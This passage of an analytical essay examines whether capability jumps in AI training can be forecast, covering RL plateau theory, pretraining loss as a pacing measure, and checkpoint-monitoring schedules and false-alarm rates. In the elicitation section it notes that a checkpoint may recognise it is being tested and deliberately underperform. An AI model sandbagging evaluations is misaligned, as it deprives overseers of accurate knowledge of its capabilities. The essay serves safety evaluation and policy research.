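With two choices, the success rate can never fall, but a third choice can make it fall for a long time. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, training came close to the best policy within about 100 steps. When they swapped the two probabilities, the policy first settled on the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move off it. A language model could similarly get stuck on a method that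 usually works, while a better but rarer method becomes even rarer.

Learning can be even slower when success requires several correct decisions in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the model becomes less and less likely to choose the best action at one point until it has learned what to do at others.

Tasks can hold each other back too. Schaul and colleagues solved a case in which two tasks, with success rates J₁ and J₂, share a parameter that helps one and hurts the other:

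dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

If J₁ is 1% and J₂ is 10%, the second term is larger and J₁ falls. The model learns the second task first, then recovers slowly on the first, which produces a long plateau. With eight tasks, Schaul and colleagues saw a series of plateaus, each much longer than the last. In such a run, a forecast based on a task's starting success rate would predict the jump too early, because the rate drops before it rises.

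### A jump from zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest jump in a language model. The researchers wrote programming puzzles in an invented language, so that the pretraining text could not have contained solutions, and used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One type of puzzle, called HAS, requires a program that recognises sequences containing a certain pattern. The model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

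The model learned nothing from GRPO when only fully correct programs earned a reward, as the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while almost no programs were fully correct. They then switched that model back to the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

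The two-choice model predicts a long plateau followed by a fast rise, but the lead time depends heavily on the starting success rate. If the rate was 0.1% when the 450 steps began, the equation implies about 47 steps between passing 1% and passing 10%, and 13 more to reach 90%. If the rate was 0.01%, these intervals shrink to about four steps and one step. Each step had 768 attempts, so at 0.01% the model would have written a correct program only about once in 13 steps. The exact gradient in the theory describes such a run poorly because the timing depends on a handful of lucky attempts.

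Partial credit could cause false alarms, even though it looks like a natural precursor to a jump. On PREPEND, a harder type of puzzle, partial credit also rose modestly and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

A flat reward is also ambiguous. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) traces most plateaus in the training of one 8-billion-parameter model to one of three causes: problems that were too easy, problems the model had practically no chance of solving, or faults in the data or checking program that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. Only the second resembles the plateau before a jump, and it may not lead to one.

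### Easier tasks and transfer

Easier problems can also help a model leave the plateau. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of transformers trained on problems of mixed difficulty. It predicts steady progress when difficulty increases smoothly, because each level makes the next learnable, and a long plateau followed by abrupt improvement when there is a gap in difficulty. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that it becomes infeasible for a simplified transformer to learn to follow a path through a network of points if the training data contain too few short paths.

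Easy problems also help in experiments. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used a path-finding task that the model could not solve at all. The methods it tested for making attempts more varied or rewards more informative all failed, but adding easier examples worked.

But the easier problems have to be of the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained their model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate types, before moving on to HAS. The model mastered HAS after training on the type that also involved matching patterns, but its score stayed low after training on the type that involved comparing numbers. The two types were about equally hard, so a developer who knew only how difficult the training tasks were could not have predicted which run would jump.

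Jumps can also spread to tasks outside the training set. Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using six separate features such as gravity or a moving container. Its score jumped to about 70% near step 200. Afterwards it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, although it had never trained on these combinations and had previously solved almost none. It still failed when the motion was qualitatively different, for example perfectly periodic. Testing only the trained tasks would have missed the ability to combine features.

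### Counting successes before training

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) came closest to using starting success to make a forecast. The researchers trained small transformers on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a good player switches to the hammer after the key has failed twice. The researchers wrote all the pretraining games, so they could set how often this switch appeared, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000.

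They then ran reinforcement learning on nine rules like this one. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine rules, 138 for none, and only 19 for some. The best predictor of a jump was the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one win by switching, which they calculated from the model's probabilities before training. The chance of a jump was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

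The number of attempts was a worse predictor of jumps. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs jumped when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only one of ten did when they were in groups of 256. A run with groups of 256 covered only 400 problems. The lock had changed in about one problem in 20, so switching could win in only about 20 groups, and extra wins within a group add little.

This fits the basic idea that rare success delays learning, but other results contradict the two-choice model. In runs where switching was too rare to learn, training reduced its small starting probability by a quarter to a half, as expected from Mei and colleagues' three-action example. The skill also spread between rules. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. So if a model is also training on related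 tasks, a success rate of zero on one task is weak evidence that it won't learn that task.

When switching was so rare that no run had learned it, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave new runs four or eight times as much training. Their formula predicts 15.1 jumps in these 20 runs, and 15 occurred. However, they had fitted the formula to 400 runs that included these 20, so the match is not an independent test. Their predictions failed for training settings outside the fitted range, such as lower learning rates or new model sizes. Their largest model had only 85 million parameters. The predicted count also reflects how likely a run is to jump, not when it will.

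A run that hasn't jumped may still do so. When they continued 30 unsuccessful runs, 21 jumped.

### Fitting reward against compute

Developers of larger models have mostly fitted curves to the reward instead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve for the success rate R after an amount of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

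Here R₀ is the starting rate, A is the final rate, C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

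These forecasts work well for gradual improvement. With B around 2, as in some of their runs, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute, which is too gradual to be a capability jump. An average over 1,000 problems could also hide jumps on individual problems. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the curves less stable, but a plateau before a jump would look most like this early period.

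In any case, early data would not be enough to determine the curve well. Suppose R₀ is close to zero and B is 2. After 1,000 hours, a run that will level off at a 60% success rate, with C_mid at 10,000 hours, has reached 0.59%. A run that will level off at only 15%, with C_mid at 5,000 hours, has reached 0.58%, and no realistic test could detect the difference.

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward curve from the training settings by treating the reward like a weight on a damped spring. The curve accounted for at least 91% of the variation in reward across three models. But the derivation assumes that the reward is already close to its final value, so it explains how learning levels off but not how the reward first rises from near zero.

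### Has anyone scored a forecast?

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods predict the rest of a training run. The results for rewards during reinforcement learning were discouraging. The best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13, where higher is better. Forecasters trained on public runs did worse than assuming that the reward would stay at its last value. None of the methods reliably identified failing runs in advance.

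Nobody seems to have published an advance forecast of a capability jump in reinforcement learning and scored it on new runs, as Howe did for induction. Researchers could do this with Sun and colleagues' puzzles by setting a warning rule on some types of puzzle and testing it unchanged on others. Types like PREPEND, where partial scores rise but the model never solves the puzzle, would test whether the rule gives false alarms.

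## How much does pretraining loss tell developers about coming capabilities?

Developers already trust one forecast before a run starts, that of the pretraining loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a common gauge of how capable AI models are becoming and of when developers should hold back. The proposal makes sense only if loss is informative about capabilities, including ones that no model has shown yet.

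### Predicting the loss of a large run from small ones

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law when developers add parameters, data or compute, so developers can use small runs to predict the loss of large ones. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

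Such a forecast uses an equation of the form

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where C is the compute and L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. A developer fits a, b and L∞ to the small runs, then puts in the large value of C. If b is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss (the part above the floor), and a 10,000-fold increase removes about 60%.

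The equation works well because the total loss averages over so many tokens that individual jumps don't show up in it. For the same reason, a good forecast of the loss doesn't by itself predict any capability. That also requires inferring abilities from loss, and the evidence that this works is much weaker.

### OpenAI's figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that intelligence comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, and that most AI methods only harness that intelligence. Pachocki therefore proposes comparing developers by their models' perplexity, and publishes OpenAI's figures for the first time, as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

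OpenAI measures the raw model's loss on code from its own repository, before reinforcement learning, and its staff joke that a model is its loss on that code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes with quotations from OpenAI staff, explains why the company uses internal code. A model that memorises better will seem more intelligent if the test text resembles the training text, and OpenAI knows that its internal code isn't on the internet.

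*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (the German news site KIberblick, 2026) lists the main figures with the abilities Pachocki connects to them, and *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the same numbers. The third column below converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability the model gives the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities |
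|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | "Further transformative capabilities" |

Going from 40% to 47% could reflect a large improvement on a small share of tokens, even though it seems a small change for the distance between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. If 95% of the tokens had not improved, the fall of 0.15 nats in average loss would amount to 3 nats on each of the others, and the model would assign the correct token about 20 times as much probability in those places.

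KIberblick reports that solutions to long-standing problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread once OpenAI switched to the model near 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

### Seven times faster since February

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, soon published an analysis of the same data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, arranged by release date. They left out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

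A forecast depends heavily on which of these slopes it uses. OpenAI would need 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later rate.

Cotra and colleagues discuss how to interpret the change and what further data would help. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. A scaling law relates loss to compute, so without that plot nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company found better methods or used more compute. The second line also covers less than a year, a short period to extrapolate from.

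One fairly mundane explanation for the bend is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay in pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had stored up, and used computing power that was already available for a larger run. If so, part of the steep slope is a one-time catch-up, and extending it would put the next threshold too early. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

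The measurements may also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

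Newer models also train on more code, so they might do better on a code test without being better in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give some reason to take this seriously. They combined training methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025 in small runs and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods only 3.7 times. OpenAI's graph uses loss on a fixed data set to compare models trained on different data. Patel and Han think such comparisons are unfair, so they judged their models by benchmark scores.

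Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of 19 open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, so the code test probably doesn't skew the results much, although nobody has repeated this check on OpenAI's own models.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply, written by one of the discoverers of scaling laws. It publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in capability.

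To compare them, Kaplan used AECI, a capability score related to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

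*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o's and o3's scores to reinforcement learning. Based on their losses alone, a developer would have expected nearly equal scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to oaoage, they had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

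GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table. It scores 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither model was trained to reason before answering. But it scores 12 points below o3, which was trained to do so. Loss therefore seems informative about capabilities when later training is similar, but a change in later training can outweigh a difference in loss.

The history of OpenAI's models supports this. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from work after pretraining. In mid-to-late 2024, between those two models, the best score on the capabilities index started to rise about twice as fast, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread. Anyone who relied on loss to warn of new capabilities would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, one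 of the largest changes in the period.

Ivanov tried to measure how much loss leaves out. The 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and all had been trained to reason. Ivanov fitted

score = c₀ + c₁ × loss + c₂ × release date

after adjusting the losses for differences in tokenizers. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. Models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year, while the best open models of the period gained 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the pace of progress would therefore continue with no improvement in loss, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed models, especially if developers could no longer lower the loss and put all their effort into later training.

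Loss can mislead within a single run too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes a test on which OLMo3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each gap is about 1% of the training so far, and a run's total loss normally hardly changes over that span. A developer who had tested only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The paper found many such swings and explains them by competing circuits, some of which repeat a familiar pattern while others work out the answer.

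### Did anyone name a capability in advance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the remark next to the graph. The objection is strong because an association found afterwards is a poor guide to which capabilities will appear next.

The remark is a little unfair to outsiders, who couldn't have made such predictions while OpenAI kept most of its losses private. If OpenAI's staff made any, they haven't published them. But Yudkowsky seems to be right about the table of abilities above, which pairs losses with things that models had already done. Such pairs are easy to find. Release dates and compute would also line up with a short list of milestones, since both have increased as models improved.

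Pretraining loss barely changed from 2023 to 2025 while abilities grew, which is some evidence against the explanation based on loss. In 2026, loss fell quickly and large gains in mathematics and cybersecurity followed, which supports that explanation. This support is weaker than it seems, however, because developers were improving reinforcement learning at the same time.

Pachocki has now made a modest but testable prediction, described in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 should bring transformative capabilities, but Pachocki doesn't know which ones and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. The prediction sets a threshold ahead of time, and the METR slopes give a rough date for reaching it. There are too few models to estimate how often such a threshold passes without anything happening. OpenAI could make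 the prediction easier to score by listing in advance the tests on which it expects sudden gains and the result that would count as a failure.

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes how OpenAI predicted the model's success on short programming problems in advance by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were mostly good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. The method only works on problems that the smaller models can already solve occasionally, so it can't forecast an ability those models don't show at all.

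Loss is more useful for predicting abilities that an earlier model has already shown. In Du and colleagues' work, exam scores began to rise quickly at a particular loss, which suggests that a larger model gains a given ability when it reaches the same loss, often well before its run ends. A developer could therefore note the loss at which the previous model became good at finding software flaws, forecast when the new run will pass it, and schedule the tests for that checkpoint. If the earlier model needed reinforcement learning to show the ability, the new model's raw checkpoint could fail the tests but still be able to learn the ability quickly.

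### S-curves against scale

Another way to get from scale to ability is to fit a curve to the ability itself. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) describes emergent abilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that has two main parameters: a threshold T, where the rise is centred, and a sharpness γ. If x is the logarithm of the scale, the simplest version is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(x − T)))

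The paper fitted S-shaped curves to 12 capabilities, and the shape held up in 47 of 48 comparisons. The curves predicted data left out of the fit four times as accurately as a power law did. The paper compares the abrupt rise to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and offers three theoretical accounts of it. One treats the model as a large system in which each part responds to the average of the others. In another, a network of internal representations suddenly becomes connected. In the third, random noise pushes training over a barrier.

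A good fit can't show which of these is right, because all three are supposed to produce the same curve. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers also produces S-shapes, and chance can too. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, so the average over many runs would look like a sigmoid that no single run follows. A power law is also a fairly easy alternative to beat, since it has no ceiling and a success rate can't rise above 100%.

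*Phase-Transitional Scaling* also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto one universal curve, which accounts for 94% of the variation. This is weak evidence for a common mechanism, because the collapse follows largely from the fits. Any sigmoid of this form becomes the same curve when plotted against γ(x − T), whatever caused the rise.

Even if a sigmoid is the correct curve, it may be of little use for forecasting before the rise. Suppose x counts tenfold increases in compute. One capability has its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and a sharpness of 3, and another has its threshold at 10²⁶ and a sharpness of 2. With 10²³ operations, both have a success rate of 0.25%, and smaller models do even worse. On a test with 100 questions, these models would usually score zero on both capabilities. With 10²⁵ operations, the first succeeds half the time and the second only 12%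 of the time. An out-of-sample test is therefore impressive only if the curve was fitted to models from before the rise and predicted the success rates of models beyond it.

The most promising result in the paper is that the complexity of the data accounts for 89% of the variation in thresholds. Developers can measure their data before training, so this result could become a forecast if someone used it to predict the threshold of a new capability and then trained the models to check. Until then, the sigmoid is mainly a good description of curves researchers have already seen. The logistic curve of the two-weight network is better justified because it follows from the rule that updates the weights, but it describes change over training time, not scale.

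### Limits that don't depend on naming the capability

Setting a speed limit on AI development takes less information from pretraining loss than warning of new capabilities does, because a limit can work even if no one knows which capabilities lie beyond it. Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

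The limit would need a unit that means the same thing at every company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 nats on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second would seem better than every model in OpenAI's table. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same test text. oaoage reports from Anthropic's reply that each company currently tests on its own code, so one can compare how fast their losses fall but not the losses themselves.

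According to KIberblick, Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the floor and that small improvements close to it could correspond to large jumps. In the scaling equation, if b is 0.1 and the floor is 0.50, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 14 times the compute. If the floor is 0.65, it takes about 2,700 times the compute. A loss of 0.70 could therefore be one large run away or far out of reach with current methods.

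The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, worries more about how companies would behave under a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, or with a company that changed its training objective for legitimate reasons. They might have to train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

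A limit on loss would also create an overhang of better training methods that companies have discovered but are not allowed to use. Someone could leak or steal these methods, and a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. Reinforcement learning would continue in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan also sees a danger that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be the riskier way to make progress, according to oaoage.

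Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer others. They argue that a temporary delay would gain time and that companies could amend the standard as its weaknesses appear. The weak connection between loss and particular abilities doesn't trouble them much, because they think developers should slow down now in any case. They would be much more in favour if the agreement also restricted the search for better pretraining methods. If Ivanov's estimate carries over to closed models, freezing the loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Kaplan proposes that companies also track several other measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

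## What would checkpoint monitoring need to give useful warning?

A limit on loss can slow a developer down even if no one has specified a capability to watch for. To get warning of a particular capability, the developer has to test checkpoints from the run itself and do most of the preparation before the run starts. Howe's induction forecasts are a good guide to what this requires, although almost every step is harder for a dangerous capability.

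### A capability with a pass mark, and a cause to watch

The developer first has to define the capability precisely enough to test for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post about a model called Astra, describes a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack those systems without human direction. That definition is clear enough for a policy, but a checkpoint test also needs a score and a pass mark. For example, the developer might count the capability as present once the model breaks into at least three of 20 hardened test networks in two consecutive evaluations.

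Monitoring should use a fixed score as the threshold for a jump. Howe first dated a jump to when a run reached half of its own highest score, but switched to fixed thresholds after an unusual score late in training made this definition unreliable for one group of Pythia checkpoints. The relative definition also wouldn't work during a live run, because nobody knows the highest score until training ends.

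Next, the developer needs a precursor that helps to cause the capability. Anything that rises steadily during training will come before every jump, so order alone is little evidence of causation. Researchers can test for causation in small runs by checking whether suppressing the precursor delays the jump and whether supplying it early hastens the jump. Gopalani and Hu did both with attention. If a precursor is necessary, the developer can also infer from its absence that the model isn't about to jump. This only works if the model has no other route to the capability, and a large model may have several.

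Researchers have no circuit-level explanation of hacking like the one they have for copying, so the realistic candidates to monitor are component skills, such as spotting a flaw in unfamiliar code, turning a flaw into a working attack, and keeping track of a long plan. A developer can measure these with ordinary tests. But most of these skills are also useful for honest programming, so they could set off a false alarm, as the previous-token head did in the language Howe built to cause one.

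### Small runs and blocked runs

Small practice runs show how long after the alarm the jump usually comes. If a new run behaves like the n practice runs, there is a 1/(n + 1) chance that its jump will follow the alarm more quickly than in any of them. That chance is about 6% with 15 practice runs and 1% with 99.

The difficult part is making sure that the new run behaves like the practice runs. The developer should vary model size, learning rate and batch size across the practice runs to find out whether the timing depends on any of them. Dangerous capabilities pose a worse problem, because small models can't break into hardened networks whatever the seed or settings. The developer could calibrate on an easier task that draws on the same component skills, but would then have to assume that the timing carries over.

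To count false alarms, the developer also needs runs in which the capability never appears. Howe distinguishes three kinds. Some runs would have jumped with more training, so an alarm in one of them is arguably correct. Others have learned the wrong internal structure. In the third kind, researchers deliberately made the capability impossible, for instance by removing the data it depends on. Mixing these kinds would distort the false-alarm rate. After one fit went wrong because there were too few runs without the capability, Howe required at least five in each of the two sets used to choose and test thresholds.

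A developer could try to block a small language model from learning to attack software by removing all text about software attacks from its training data, but the model might still work out some attacks from ordinary code. The developer would have to test the model thoroughly after training before counting the capability as blocked in that run.

### How many false alarms?

Howe's 33 silent blocked runs still allow a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%. If the true rate is q, the chance of n silent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of blocked runs needed to rule out a given rate:

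| False-alarm rate to rule out | Blocked runs needed, all silent |
|---|---|
| 9% | 32 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | About 6,000 |

The last row matters because a developer would want to watch for many capabilities at once. If 100 independent monitors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm during a run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the average is five per run. To bring the chance of any false alarm down to 5%, each monitor would need a rate of about 0.05%. Establishing that rate would require training 6,000 blocked models of a useful size for each monitor, which no developer will do.

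These rates have to refer to a whole run. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 60% of runs with 18 checkpoints. In practice the errors won't be independent. A change in the learning rate might trigger false alarms in many monitors at once, which staff could easily mistake for strong evidence of a capability jump.

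Requiring two signals to agree before issuing a warning greatly reduces false alarms but misses more jumps. If each signal has an independent 5% false-alarm rate per run, both misfire in 0.25% of runs. Monitoring 100 such pairs produces at least one false alarm in 22% of runs, compared with 99% for 100 single signals. If each signal catches 90% of jumps and their misses are also independent, the pair catches 81%.

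Whether five false alarms per run are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. If each one starts a three-day evaluation while training continues, the five add 15 days of evaluation work. If training stops for three days each time, a 90-day run takes 105 days, and staff will probably learn to ignore the alarms. It therefore makes sense to evaluate first while training continues, and to pause only if the evaluation doesn't resolve the concern.

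### The timing in a 90-day run

Suppose a run lasts 90 days at a constant pace and the precursor crosses its alarm threshold on day 60. If the jump comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, as in Howe's small models, it will come between day 66.6 and day 81.6. The developer seems to have 6.6 to 21.6 days of warning.

Testing and evaluation use up some of that time. If the developer tests a checkpoint every five days, the precursor may cross the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed for almost five days. If the evaluation then takes three days, the alarm comes up to eight days late, on day 68, and the jump could already have happened on day 66.6.

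Widely spaced checkpoints also make the forecast less precise. If the precursor is below the threshold on day 55 and above it on day 60, it could have crossed at any point in between, so the forecast range for the jump runs from about day 61 to day 82. The results come back on day 63, when part of that range has already passed.

The developer can avoid most of this delay by running the two kinds of test on separate schedules. A precursor measurement could take a couple of hours if it is an attention score or a short test of a component skill. Only the full evaluation of the dangerous capability takes three days, and the developer can hold off on running it until the alarm goes off. With daily precursor measurements that take about two hours, the longest delay is 1.1 days.

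| Precursor crosses threshold | Range for the jump | Shortest lead | Left after an 8-day delay | Left after a 1.1-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 22.2 to 27.2 | 2.2 days | None | 1.1 days |
| Day 40 | Day 44.4 to 54.4 | 4.4 days | None | 3.3 days |
| Day 60 | Day 66.6 to 81.6 | 6.6 days | None | 5.5 days |
| Day 80 | Day 88.8 to 108.8 | 8.8 days | 0.8 days | 7.7 days |

Even with daily measurements, an alarm on day 20 or day 40 may not leave much more time than a three-day evaluation needs. The shortest lead is always 11% of the time elapsed, so the tests should be closest together early in the run. Testing each time the run grows 3% longer would use about a quarter of the shortest lead at every stage and take about 75 tests between day 10 and day 90.

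In the last row, most of the range lies after the end of the run, so the finished model may pass every test and still be close to a jump. The jump could then come when the developer, or someone who has stolen the weights, trains the model further.

All these dates depend on the ratio holding for a frontier run, which nobody has shown. It is also unclear which step to count from. Howe counted from the first step of training, but a model that starts reinforcement learning has already been through pretraining, and developers often change the data partway through a run.

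Developers initially planned much wider spacing. In the first versions of their safety frameworks, in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI intended to test at every doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods), Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. All three have since revised their frameworks. If the last test falls on day 90 of a steady run, the previous one falls on day 45, day 22.5 or day 15 respectively, so none of these schedules would catch a precursor that appears on day 60.

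A forum post from that time, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that Anthropic's spacing could be unsafe. It reasoned that in-context learning had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another change in risk might plausibly take a threefold increase or less. Olsson and colleagues' measurements strengthen this argument, because most of the rise in in-context learning took only a doubling of compute.

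UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that developers test a model when it passes the previous best results on general benchmarks during training, when it gains new tools, or when outside advances give users new ways to bring out its abilities. This is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but it could miss a jump in one narrow ability, because such a jump may not change general benchmark results much.

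### Why a checkpoint's plain score can mislead

A low score shows only that a model failed under the conditions of the test. A pretraining checkpoint may have the necessary knowledge but not follow the instructions, or it may lack a tool, such as a program for running and debugging code. It may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Someone who stole the weights would have plenty of time to try other prompts and tools and to train the model further, so testing without this kind of elicitation can make a checkpoint look much safer than it is.

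Elicitation also has to stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. If the evaluators find a better prompt between day 40 and day 45, the score may jump even though the model has hardly changed. When they improve their methods, they should retest earlier checkpoints.

Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task, is a strong form of elicitation that can also serve as a forecast. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of open language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on test-like questions. The fine-tuned models began to do better than chance earlier in pretraining than models given only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they were trained on, the earlier the improvement began.

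To turn this into a forecast, Snell and colleagues described accuracy as a flat line that bends upward once the pretraining loss L falls below some value E:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here B is the score before the bend and A is the steepness after it. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C

The parameters k, α, C, A and B were fitted to many fine-tuned checkpoints. Setting D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt then gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

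For example, suppose that accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.3 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.2 after 1,600, and at 2.1 after 400. Each fourfold reduction in examples lowers this threshold by 0.1. Extrapolating to about six examples gives a threshold of 1.8, and a developer can use the forecast of the run's loss to estimate when the run will reach it.

On four benchmarks, including exam questions and school mathematics problems, the predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true bend and often much closer. In some cases, Snell and colleagues predicted the bend accurately using models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. The most informative fine-tuning sets often contained a few hundred examples. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly after fine-tuning, so a developer can use checkpoints from a single run instead of training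 a family of models.

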